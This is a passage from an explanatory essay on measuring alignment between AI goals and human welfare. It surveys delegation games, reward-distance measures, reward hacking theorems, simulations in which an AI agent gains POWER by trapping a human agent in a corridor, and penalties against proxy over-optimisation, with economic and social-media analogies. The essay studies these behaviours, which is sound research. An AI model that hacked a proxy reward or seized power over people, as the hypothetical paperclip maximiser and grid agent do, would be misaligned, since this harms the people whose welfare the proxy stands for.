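A bad result for the town might come from a conflict of goals, or from a failure to reach a bargain that both sides would have preferred, as in the prisoner's dilemma between people and AI systems. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates these two sources of loss in games where several people, the principals, each hand their decisions to a machine.

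In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road if it is the only one there, but 3 or 0 if both cars take the same road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each, whereas they would have averaged 4 if one had taken the beach road. Even if each car's goals exactly match its passenger's, the passengers lose 1 each on average.

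Sourbut and colleagues divide the possible failures into four: an agent's goal may differ from its principal's, an agent may be bad at pursuing its own goal, the agents' goals may differ from one another's, or the agents may be bad at working together. They give each failure its own measure and prove that the four can occur in any combination.

To compare an agent's goal with its principal's, they first shift and rescale both, so that goals expressing the same preferences become identical. They then subtract half the distance between them from 1. With the choices they make for their experiments, this works out as

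alignment = 1 − √((1 − r)/2),

where r is the correlation between the two goals over all outcomes. They considered counting only the outcomes that capable players would reach. They decided against it because the score would then depend on the players' skill, whereas they wanted to know how far the preferences themselves agree.

This brings back the problem of the reference distribution. If conversions make up 1% of cases in the five-plan town, the maximiser's alignment with the residents is about 0.77, and it converts the town anyway. Sourbut and colleagues do prove a limit on what people can lose. For one person and one perfectly capable agent, the limit is

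loss ≤ 4 × K × (spread of W) × (1 − alignment),

where K is large if some outcomes have very little weight. In this town K is about 10, so the formula permits a loss of more than 20, when the most that the residents can lose is 8. A high score over common outcomes therefore guarantees nothing about a rare one.

The separation is still useful because the remedies differ. Courts and contracts can help people and a paperclip maximiser reach a bargain, but they don't change its goal. Even perfectly aligned and capable agents guarantee the principals only some point on the Pareto frontier, and which point depends on the weight the agents give each principal.

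In experiments with small random games, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure and depended more on alignment than on capability, probably because coordination is easy when a game has only about ten outcomes. When they tried to estimate the measures from limited observations, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, since an observer who only sees agents of one skill level may never see what more skilled agents would have achieved.

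### Counting conflicts in a large group

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment as the probability that two agents picked at random hold incompatible goals, because comparing every pair of goals in detail is impractical with thousands of people and machines. The paper calculates this probability separately for each problem area, since two agents may agree about roads and disagree about schools.

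Suppose 100 agents disagree about a field, which has room for only one use. If 60 want houses and 40 want a paperclip factory, the chance of picking one from each side is

2 × 60 × 40 / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.48.

In a large population with k incompatible goals, misalignment is greatest when the agents divide evenly among the goals, where it approaches (k − 1)/k. Kierans and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. To combine several problem areas, they weight each disagreement between two agents by how much the two care about that area, then take the average.

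This model requires someone to rate the incompatibility of each pair of goals from 0 to 1, and the rating for paperclips and housing depends on whether there is another field nearby. The basic formula also counts every agent equally. If 99 residents want houses and one superintelligent machine wants the factory, misalignment is only 0.02, which describes the population fairly but is a poor forecast of what will happen to the field.

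### Comparing goals over many steps

Agents that act over time usually have a reward function as their goal. It assigns a number to each step based on the agent's state, its action and the state that followed. The agent maximises the weighted sum of these rewards, where each reward's weight is γ times the previous one's and γ is slightly less than 1.

Comparing two reward functions number by number can be misleading. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out, a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its own negative, though the two rank all plans in opposite orders. They list three changes that leave the ranking of plans as it was:

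- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for −Φ(starting state), which no plan can alter.
- **Redistribution** over next states changes the rewards for particular results of an action but keeps their average. If deliveries arrive half the time, paying 10 for each arrival is equivalent to paying 5 for each attempt.

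Two reward functions rank all plans alike only if these changes, alone or combined, turn one into the other. A good measure should therefore assign such functions a distance of zero. Researchers have proposed three main measures, which differ in what they ignore and in whether they use the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of moving from one state to another).

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Uses the dynamics? | What its designers proved |
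|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scaling and shaping | No | A limit on the loss from optimal plans |
| DARD | Scaling and shaping | Yes | No limit on losses |
| STARC | Scaling, shaping and redistribution | Yes | Upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss |

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, which removes the shaping from both functions and then computes √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between what remains. To remove the shaping, EPIC averages over pairs of states drawn independently, many of which could never follow each other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function may give inaccurate values for steps unlike any it was trained on. Its measure, DARD, therefore uses next states that the environment allows.

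STARC, a family of measures, goes further by treating two rewards as the same if they have the same average in this environment. This lets Skalse and colleagues limit how much people lose when an agent switches to any plan that its own goal rates at least as highly as its current one. A small distance between the two rewards guarantees that the loss is small, while a large distance means that at least one such switch causes a large loss. They also prove that any other measure with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

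The same two goals can be identical under STARC in one environment and opposite in another. Suppose a machine decides each day whether to run a factory that also powers the town. The paperclip reward is 1 if the factory runs and 0 otherwise. The wellbeing reward is 1 if the factory runs without causing smog, −1 if it runs and causes smog, and 0 if it stays idle.

If the factory's filter works on three days out of four, a day of running is worth 0.5 to the town on average. Both goals then rank plans by how often the factory runs, and the STARC distance is zero. If the filter works on only one day in four, a day of running is worth −0.5 on average, the rankings are exactly opposite, and the distance is as large as it can be.

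EPIC puts the two goals about 0.71 apart in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it weights clean, smoggy and idle days equally. DARD, as Skalse and colleagues define it, also gives 0.71 both times, because it uses the dynamics only to remove shaping and these rewards contain no shaping that depends on the filter. In environments where today's state affects tomorrow's, the DARD distance can change with the dynamics too.

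### Different goals always conflict somewhere

Measures of distance allow for degrees of agreement. One can also ask whether two goals could ever disagree about which of two plans is better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two plans, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the values that the two goals give to a plan. The definition refers to a particular environment and a particular set of plans.

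Their main theorem covers the set of all stochastic plans, in which the agent may choose its actions at random, and holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A pair of goals is hackable unless one of them rates all plans equally or both rank all plans in the same order.

The reason is geometric. We can describe a plan by how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A plan's value under any goal is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with weights that depend on the goal. If the agent can adjust its plan slightly in every direction, then for two goals with different weights, some adjustment will nearly always raise the plan's value under one and lower it under the other. The exceptions are the cases the theorem excludes.

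The town without conversion shows that hackability can mean little in practice. Its four plans rank in the same order for paperclips and for wellbeing. Suppose the agent can also use a lottery with a 75% chance of building the large factory and a 25% chance of staying idle. The lottery has an expected yield of 5.25 paperclips and 6.5 units of wellbeing, while the staffed factory yields 5 paperclips and 7 units of wellbeing. The lottery is therefore better for paperclips but worse for wellbeing, which makes the pair of goals hackable, as the theorem implies. But a maximiser would choose neither option, and would instead build the large factory for certain, which is also the best plan for the residents.

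Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable pair need not lead to any harm. They use it anyway because real training often ends in a plan that falls short of the best, and because an agent can improve suddenly in ways that nobody predicted. If we can't predict which plans an agent will pass through, a guarantee has to cover all of them.

### Restricting the plans

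Limiting the agent to good plans doesn't remove every conflict. The theorem still applies to the set of all plans within some fixed distance of the best possible score, and to the set of plans that involve almost no chance. If the agent in the town without conversion considers only lotteries expected to yield at least 6 of the possible 7 paperclips, some pairs still conflict, but none of these lotteries leaves the residents below about 7.1. The restriction makes the conflicts harmless here, but the theorem doesn't measure how harmful conflicts are. In the original town, the same kind of restriction would leave mostly plans that convert the town.

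The result changes if the agent has only a finite list of plans, such as all plans that involve no chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any goal there is then a different goal that never conflicts with it and isn't indifferent between all plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem slightly by requiring that the plans' visit frequencies not all lie on a single line, because along a line two weighted sums either rise together or move in opposite directions.

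A household robot illustrates the difference. It can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally.

If the owner rewards the robot for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, its goal never conflicts with hers, and at worst it is indifferent about the kitchen. If she rewards it for the attic alone, it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, but she doesn't. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a goal can safely leave details out only if, taken together, they matter no more than any one thing it includes.

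Even the first agreement fails if lotteries are allowed. One plan is to clean the attic. Another is to clean the kitchen and toss a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom too. The attic plan has a reward of 1 for the robot and a value of 1 for the owner. The coin-toss plan has an average reward of 0.5 for the robot and an average value of 1.5 for the owner, so the robot prefers the attic plan and the owner prefers the coin-toss plan.

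The theorem for finite lists shows only that some other goal agrees with a given one, not that paperclips and wellbeing agree on any particular list. On the original five plans they don't. But a short enough list can make almost any two goals agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a learned goal and the true one don't conflict over two plans, the best one by the learned goal and a reference plan. That is close to asking whether the maximiser's gain over a single baseline is negative, which is a much easier test to pass than agreement about every pair of plans.

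Changing the environment can also reverse a ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* holds the goal fixed and compares two sets of transition probabilities. If the agent can use lotteries and the two sets give different rankings of plans, they put at least two plans in opposite orders, unless one set makes every plan equally good. So two paperclip maximisers in different environments can disagree about which plan is better. For transition probabilities, even restricting the agent to a finite list of plans doesn't always allow the rankings to differ without reversing the order of some pair. The paper does derive a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal larger than a chosen size becomes possible.

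### Using measurements in a new environment

If agreement depends on the environment, a measurement made in one environment may be a poor guide to another. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has powered a town for twenty years and scores 1 on Kosoy's measure every year. Then it discovers how to turn the town into paperclips, and the score falls to 0. The residents could not have predicted this from the twenty earlier scores. When people say that an agent is on their side, they usually mean that it would act well in a wide range of situations, and a score for one choice in one situation can't establish that.

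A possible reply is to compare the goals directly and leave the environment out, as EPIC does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* found that the distance between a learned reward function and the true one predicted how well an agent trained on the learned one would perform, even in new environments. This is good evidence that closeness between goals can carry over from one environment to another. But the learned functions were attempts to copy the true one. For unrelated goals such as paperclips and wellbeing, a middling distance is much less informative, since a distance of 0.71 was compatible with perfect agreement when the filter worked and complete opposition when it didn't.

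Another reply is to measure across a range of environments and weight each by its probability. Let p be the chance that conversion is possible in the five-plan town. The maximiser then produces an expected wellbeing of 8(1 − p), which is better than the idle agent's 2 if p is below 0.75. But records of other towns may not be enough to estimate p, because it depends on what can be done with steel, soil and people, and on how much of that the agent will discover.

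The causes of a result often carry over to new conditions better than the result itself. An engineer who knows that the factory and the town draw on the same river can predict that they will compete for water in a drought, even if she has only taken measurements in wet years, when paperclip output and wellbeing rose together.

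## Whether unrelated goals bring agents into conflict: evidence from artificial agents

In a simulation, researchers can put two agents with unrelated goals in the same small world and test whether situations that suit one also tend to suit the other. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) reports experiments of this kind in which a good situation for one agent tended to be a bad one for the other.

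We would expect this from instrumental convergence, since agents that want the same means will often get them at each other's expense. But the result also depends on the goals the researchers gave the agents.

### POWER

The experiments use a measure called POWER, which Alex Turner and colleagues had defined for a single agent. POWER is the future reward an agent can expect from a situation, averaged over many goals that it might have. An agent with high POWER would do well from where it is, whatever it turned out to want. In a state s,

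POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over goals, R(s) is the reward in the present state, and V(s) is the weighted sum of rewards from s onwards if the agent follows the best plan for its goal. As before, each reward's weight is γ times the previous one's. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward that the agent gets whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the sum into a weighted average, so POWER is on the same scale as a single reward.

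For example, suppose every state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its next step. If it can reach just one state, its POWER is 0.5. If it can reach two, it takes the better one, which is worth 0.67 on average. With four, the average value of the best state is 0.8. Each extra option increases POWER by less than the one before.

The correlation between two agents' POWER shows whether the same starting points suit both, but not whether one agent's choices help or harm the other.

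### The human learns first

Both agents in the experiments are computer programs, which the researchers call the human and the AI. They move around a grid at the same time, one step after another, and each gets a reward at every step. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers draw a pair of goals at random, one for each agent.
2. The human learns the best plan for its goal while the AI moves at random.
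3. The researchers freeze the human's plan, and the AI learns the best plan for its own goal against it.
4. They calculate how much reward each agent then gets from every possible starting position.

Averaging over many pairs of goals gives each agent's POWER. The order of learning reflects an assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that they would seem to it to be standing still. The human's plan was the best available while the AI moved at random. It may be a poor plan once the AI has learned, but the human can't revise it.

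The smallest grid is three cells by three. The agents may share a cell, so there are 81 combinations of positions. If the agents have identical goals, they always get the same reward, so the correlation between their POWER must be 1. The human has slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the centre offers more options and the AI makes better use of them on the human's behalf.

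If the goals are unrelated, the correlation falls to about −0.5. The human now has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and it loses POWER as the AI gains options. The AI's POWER hardly depends on where the human is, probably because the AI can adapt almost perfectly to a plan that never changes.

The researchers also mixed the two cases by giving a pair of agents identical goals with probability β and unrelated goals otherwise, which makes β the correlation between the agents' rewards. The correlation between their POWER rose steadily with β and reached zero when β was about 0.2, meaning that one pair in five had identical goals and the rest had unrelated ones. We can't infer from this what would happen between two agents who agree about a fifth of what they want, and a different way of mixing the goals could give a different figure.

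### A maze and a blocked corridor

Harris and simonsdsuo then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells, with junctions, corridors and dead ends. They compared short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), whose next step carries 90% of the weight in POWER, with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), whose next step carries 1%. They also tried forbidding the agents to share a cell, which lets one agent block the other. The goals were unrelated throughout. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

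| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduces opposition between short-sighted agents and increases it between far-sighted ones. When two short-sighted agents stand next to each other, each loses a possible move. With the human in one corridor position and the AI beside it, the rule lowers the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. If the AI is at a junction instead, out of the human's way, the rule lowers the human's POWER only from 0.653 to 0.651. Both agents therefore have an interest in keeping apart, which offsets some of the opposition between them.

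A dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze also matters to far-sighted agents. If the human is inside and the AI can reach the exit first, the AI can block it and trap the human. The AI's POWER is highest in exactly the positions where it can do this, and the human's POWER is much lower there than in nearby positions. In one example, the AI is still two steps away from blocking the exit.

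When the researchers varied γ, this option had no visible effect on the AI's POWER until γ was somewhere above 0.9. The effect then appeared fairly abruptly, which they hadn't expected. Someone who had tested only less patient agents would have had no warning that a more patient one would gain from trapping the human.

### What the agents care about

In these experiments, the AI gains by trapping the human in the corridor because this lets it control the human's position, which partly determines its own reward. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are. The human might get 0.9 for being in the centre while the AI is in the top left corner, but only 0.1 for being in the centre after the AI has moved one cell along. Harris and simonsdsuo explain in a footnote that each time the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards, and vice versa. Each agent therefore cares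 where the other is, though in unrelated ways.

If each agent cared only about its own position and could not block the other, the correlation would be exactly zero. The human's POWER would then depend only on its own cell, h, and the AI's only on its own cell, a. Call these f(h) and g(a). Across all combinations of positions, every h occurs equally often with every a, so

E[f(h) × g(a)] = E[f(h)] × E[g(a)].

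The covariance is the difference between the two sides, which is zero, so the correlation is also zero. This holds even if the same cells are good for both agents, because both can occupy the same cell at once.

A smaller example shows how rewards for pairs of positions produce a negative correlation. Both agents look only one step ahead, and each has either one or two cells it can move to. The rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the human plans expecting the AI to move at random, as in the experiments.

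| Cells open to the human | Cells open to the AI | AI's POWER | Human's POWER, rewards for pairs of cells | Human's POWER, rewards for its own cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The correlation between the agents' POWER is −0.17 if the human's rewards depend on both agents' cells and zero if they depend only on the human's own cell. The difference comes entirely from the last row. There, the human must judge each of its two cells by the average of two rewards, one for each place the AI might go. Averages vary less than single rewards, so the better of two averages is not as good as the better of two single rewards.

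The agents in this example don't compete for anything. Since the AI's goal is unrelated to the human's, a skilled AI is as likely to choose a cell that suits the human as one that doesn't. The same is true of an AI that moves at random, so the AI's skill causes the human no loss. The loss of 0.05 in the last row is relative to an AI that the human knows will stay where it is. The short-sighted experiments put most of the weight on the next step, so much of their negative correlation may come from uncertainty about where the AI will move. Over longer horizons the AI's skill can do more damage, because the human keeps following a plan it made for a different AI.

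This weakens the evidence from the blocked corridor more than the evidence from the small example. The human's rewards can reasonably depend on both agents, since people care about what a factory does to the air and the river. But the paperclip maximiser cares about people only as far as they affect the number of paperclips. In the small example, the correlation is still −0.17 if the AI's rewards depend only on its own cell and the human's depend on both cells. In the blocked corridor, an AI that cared only about its own cell would have a reason to trap the human only if the human might otherwise get in its way.

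The experiments therefore support the conclusion that two agents' situations can be opposed even though their goals have nothing in common, if what one agent does affects what the other cares about. This is narrower than the claim that unrelated goals lead to conflict. Experiments with random rewards can't establish how often such opposition occurs outside a grid.

The researchers warn that a correlation between rewards is too crude a measure of agreement for real use, because two agents' rewards could correlate strongly overall even if the AI's highest rewards coincided with the human's lowest, as in the town where conversions are rare. They report a handful of cases from hundreds of experiments and describe their conclusions as based on anecdotal examples. The results also depend fairly strongly on how the AI behaves while the human is learning. A human that learned alongside a predictable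 AI was easier to exploit later than one that learned alongside a random AI.

A positive correlation wouldn't rule out conflict either. Two friends playing the building game Minecraft may benefit from many of the same situations, because they can use each other's buildings, but they can't both mine the same block of gold.

### Goals that agree in ordinary use

Designers usually give a machine a proxy that seems to correlate with what they want, rather than a goal drawn at random. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a remedy in the five settings described earlier, where optimising such a proxy without restraint did harm. The remedy penalises the agent for departing too far from ordinary behaviour.

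The proxies failed in different ways. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. In the insulin simulation, it gave the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In the tomato world, it gave the robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. The table gives scores on the true objective. Higher is better, and different rows use different scales.

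| Setting | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy, no restraint | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With the penalty, the agent did better than ordinary behaviour in every setting. In the traffic and insulin settings it achieved most of the improvement gained by training on the true objective, but in the pandemic setting it achieved little of it. The language-model result is harder to interpret because the researchers used a larger learned model of human preferences in place of the true objective, and they found that an agent could exploit that model too if it optimised hard enough.

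The penalty follows from a theorem. Let b(x) be how often x happens under ordinary behaviour and q(x) how often it happens under the agent's plan, where x is a state together with an action. The difference between the two is

χ² = Σ q(x)² / b(x) − 1,

which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence. It is zero if the agent behaves as usual and very large if the agent often does something that is ordinarily rare. If P and W have a correlation r above zero under ordinary behaviour, then

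gain in W ≥ (1/r) × [gain in P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

with both gains measured in standard deviations. An agent that makes the right-hand side positive has certainly improved W, even if it knows nothing about W except r.

If choosing a plan counts as a single action, the theorem applies to the town where conversion makes up 1% of plans and the correlation between paperclips and wellbeing is 0.89. Ordinary behaviour there gives an expected wellbeing of 5.2.

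| What the agent does | Gain in paperclips (standard deviations) | χ² term to subtract | Guaranteed change in wellbeing | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts the town | 2.33 | 4.50 | −5.9 | −5.2 |
| Builds the large factory | 1.25 | 0.79 | +1.2 | +2.8 |
| Follows the mix with the best guarantee | 1.16 | 0.59 | +1.6 | +2.1 |

An agent that maximises the guarantee follows a mix that builds the large factory 73% of the time, runs the staffed factory 21% of the time and converts the town 6% of the time. Expected wellbeing rises to 7.3, but the danger to the town becomes six times greater, because the theorem's guarantee covers only the average. If nobody had ever converted a town, b(x) would be zero for that plan and the penalty would be infinite, so the agent would never choose it.

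### Choosing what to penalise

Designers of language models usually penalise KL divergence instead. In the earlier example, where a one-in-a-billion chance rose to one in 100,000, the KL divergence was less than 0.0001, while the χ² divergence was about 0.1, more than a thousand times as large. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that χ² divergence grows much faster as an action becomes more frequent than usual, so penalising it discourages rare and extreme behaviour more strongly. In their experiments, the χ² penalty usually did as well as the KL penalty or better, although a version of the KL penalty gave the best result in the pandemic experiment (−10.24).

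It also matters whether the designer compares actions or their results. A policy in the insulin simulation may give only slightly less insulin than usual at each step, so each action looks almost normal, but over many steps the patient's glucose can move far outside the healthy range. The researchers proved that a penalty on actions alone can't in general guarantee an improvement in the true objective. In the pandemic and insulin simulations, penalties that also counted the states the agent reached brought a clear improvement over ordinary behaviour, but penalties on actions alone did not.

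A paperclip maker could pass a comparison of actions in the same way. Each month it might buy slightly more land than an ordinary factory does, and after enough months no town would be left. Comparing states would reveal the change if the record of ordinary behaviour included enough towns to show how much land a factory normally owns.

The results in the table use the penalty strength that gave the best score on the true objective. A designer who couldn't measure that objective would have to choose the strength another way, and a poor choice can undo the benefit. In the traffic simulation, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one left the score at about −54,000, nearly as bad as with no penalty.

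### Preparing for the least favourable goal

In April 2026, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* proposed that the agent should prepare for the worst. The new method considers every goal that has a correlation r with the proxy under ordinary behaviour, and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. The result resembles the earlier penalty, but it gives the exact worst case:

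r × gain in P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in P)²).

For the large factory, this raises the guaranteed gain in wellbeing from 1.2 to 1.4. When the goals are unrelated, r is zero and the expression can't rise above zero, so the most an agent can guarantee is that people will be no worse off than usual, which it can do by behaving as usual. Some plans might still help people a great deal, but the agent could not tell which ones from the paperclip count and a correlation of zero.

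The next table compares the new method with the earlier penalty in the same five settings. The first three columns of figures give the score on the true objective. The last two give the score under the least favourable goal, in standard deviations from ordinary behaviour. These two columns exclude states and actions that ordinary behaviour never reaches.

| Setting | Ordinary behaviour | Earlier penalty | New method | Worst case, earlier penalty | Worst case, new method |
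|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The new method has a better worst case in every setting, by a very large margin in traffic and the pandemic. On the actual objective, it does better in two settings and worse in three. In the pandemic, the earlier penalty scores below ordinary behaviour here, though it scored above it in Laidlaw and colleagues' own runs. A designer who is fairly sure what people want might therefore still prefer the earlier penalty in traffic, while one who is unsure would have a reason to accept the new method's somewhat lower score in exchange for its better worst case.

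The worst case is −5,310,000 standard deviations because rare events hardly affect a correlation. A goal can assign a huge loss to a rare event and still correlate well with the proxy, so if the agent makes that event more frequent than usual, the worst case is huge too. Hardly anyone has a goal like this, and the paper acknowledges that preparing for every possible goal can make an agent too cautious. But a paperclip maximiser might convert a town, and people would worry about a rare event with a loss that large.

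### When nobody knows the correlation

Both methods depend on r, which a designer who can't observe the true objective doesn't know. The paper tested nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of four settings. Only 13 of the 36 agents trained with the new method beat ordinary behaviour on the true objective. In traffic, only those trained with r set to 0.3 or 0.4 did, and at 0.9 the score was about −1,337, compared with −1,004 for ordinary behaviour. Agents trained with the earlier penalty at matching strengths beat ordinary behaviour in 15 of 36 cases, although designers would normally try a wider range of strengths for that method.

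*Robust Optimization* chooses r by looking for the best worst-case score, which doesn't require knowledge of the true objective. The chosen values all gave agents that beat ordinary behaviour, which is better evidence for the method than the 13 out of 36 might suggest. The paper also notes that a designer could estimate r by asking people to rate a sample of states and actions, and then plan for the lower end of the likely range. That would measure agreement over common events much more accurately than over rare ones, unless the sample was very large or deliberately included rare cases.

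Another version of the method assumes that the true objective is a weighted sum of known features, such as the speed of the cars and the distance between them, and that only the weights are uncertain. This rules out most of the bizarre goals and shows designers which features an agent is most likely to sacrifice. In traffic, the least favourable goal put most of its weight on the distance between cars.

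This version scored −9.90 on the true objective in the pandemic, the best result there. Under the least favourable goal built from the proxy's own features, it still did 0.65 standard deviations better than ordinary behaviour. But those features left out political cost, and when the goal could include that too, the worst case fell to −0.17. In traffic, where the true objective counts commuting time and the proxy counts speed, the worst case fell from 0.20 to −0.12.

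## Whether people stay useful: evidence from economies, working animals and online platforms

Governments, farmers and companies have long pursued quantities such as output, crops and advertising revenue, sometimes helping and sometimes harming the people and animals involved. These cases are messier than experiments with artificial agents, but they help show what keeps two quantities rising together. In some cases the link ended because somebody found a substitute for the workers or animals it depended on. In others, somebody pursued one quantity too hard, or neither quantity had ever caused the other.

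### Output and welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, compared GDP per person with a broader measure of welfare. They imagine someone who will live as a random member of a country's population, and ask what fraction of American consumption would make life as a random American equally attractive. In the simplest version of their calculation, the value of a life is

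life expectancy × (u + log c + v − σ²/2),

where c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure, σ measures how unequal consumption is, and u is a constant that affects how much an extra year of life is worth.

GDP and welfare had a correlation of 0.98 across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, and 0.96 across 152 countries with cruder data. The two still differed widely in some countries. The table shows examples from 2007, with the United States set at 100.

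| Country | GDP per person | Welfare | Main reasons for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 70 | 92 | Longer lives, more leisure, less inequality |
| Norway | 113 | 81 | Saves much of its oil income, so consumes only 46% of its GDP |
| Singapore | 117 | 57 | Long working hours, consumes only 43% of its GDP |
| Botswana | 25 | 4 | Life expectancy of 52, high inequality, low consumption |

These gaps hardly affect the correlation because incomes differ far more, by a factor of over 64 among the 13 countries. Part of the correlation follows from the definition, since countries consume some of what they produce. The welfare measure leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, so it wouldn't reflect any damage growth did to them.

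No country in the data pursued GDP at any cost, so the correlation can't tell us what would happen if one did. Jones and Klenow point out that long hours and high investment raise GDP but have costs that GDP doesn't count. Their formula gives an idea of what would happen if a government pushed working hours much further. They set the value of leisure at

v = −7.1 × (hours worked / 5,840)²,

where 5,840 is the number of waking hours in a year. Americans worked 836 hours on average in 2007, counting children and retired people. Suppose that output and consumption rise in proportion to hours, and that nothing else changes.

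| Hours worked per person | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 836 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,672 | 200 | 129 |
| 3,344 | 400 | 45 |
| 5,840 | 699 | 0.7 |

The last two rows assume working hours far beyond those the formula was meant for, and they ignore the deaths that such hours would cause. But they show how a maximiser could ruin people by pursuing a quantity that has a 0.98 correlation with their welfare. Extra output helps people here because it pays for consumption, but it harms them once the lost leisure outweighs that gain.

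Milder pursuit of economic growth has coincided with large gains in welfare. Between 1980 and 2007, Singaporeans' average working hours rose from 1,058 to 1,251 a year, and their consumption fell from 50% to 43% of GDP. Their welfare still grew by 6.0% a year, slightly faster than income, mainly because they lived almost nine years longer. In Botswana over the same period, income grew by 6.3% a year and welfare by only 2.9%. About a third of that difference came from AIDS, which cut life expectancy from 60.5 to 52.1 years. Most of the rest came from a fall in consumption from 82% to 48% of GDP, and a little came from longer working hours. High investment and long hours help to raise GDP, so part of the gap between income growth and welfare growth came from the way Botswana's economy grew.

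### Engagement and satisfaction

Social media companies choose which posts to show partly by predicting what each user will reply to, share or linger over. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined whether users want the posts this method selects. They recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from.

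The researchers didn't change anyone's feed, so this was an audit of the ranking, not a field experiment. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The table shows the difference between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
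| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | not applicable | +0.24 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones. The second effect is modest. If ratings followed a bell curve, users would still rate a ranked political tweet above a recent one about 45% of the time. After reading the ranked tweets, users also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

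People reply to tweets that interest them and to tweets that make them angry, so the link between engagement and satisfaction was probably never causal. Among political tweets, the ranking seems to have favoured anger. The audit tested only the ranking Twitter was using, so it can't show whether a more aggressive one would make users less satisfied.

It also does not measure wellbeing over months or years. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found that ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political groups. The participants in Milli and colleagues' own study were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

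The researchers also ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A company that ranked tweets by stated preferences instead of engagement would satisfy its users better, but might do little to make them less hostile to each other.

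### Working horses

Twitter needs users because it tries to keep their attention. Farmers once needed horses in a similar way, until tractors could pull the plough. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, when tractors were still rare, and about 3 million by 1960, when tractors and lorries did nearly all the work.

The horses were as strong as ever, but their work was worth less once tractors could do it. Suppose a horse does work worth $200 a year and costs $120 to keep. If a tractor can do the same work for $80, the horse saves the farmer only $80, which is less than it costs to keep, so he has no reason to replace it when it dies. Farmers wanted crops just as much as before, but they no longer needed horses to grow them.

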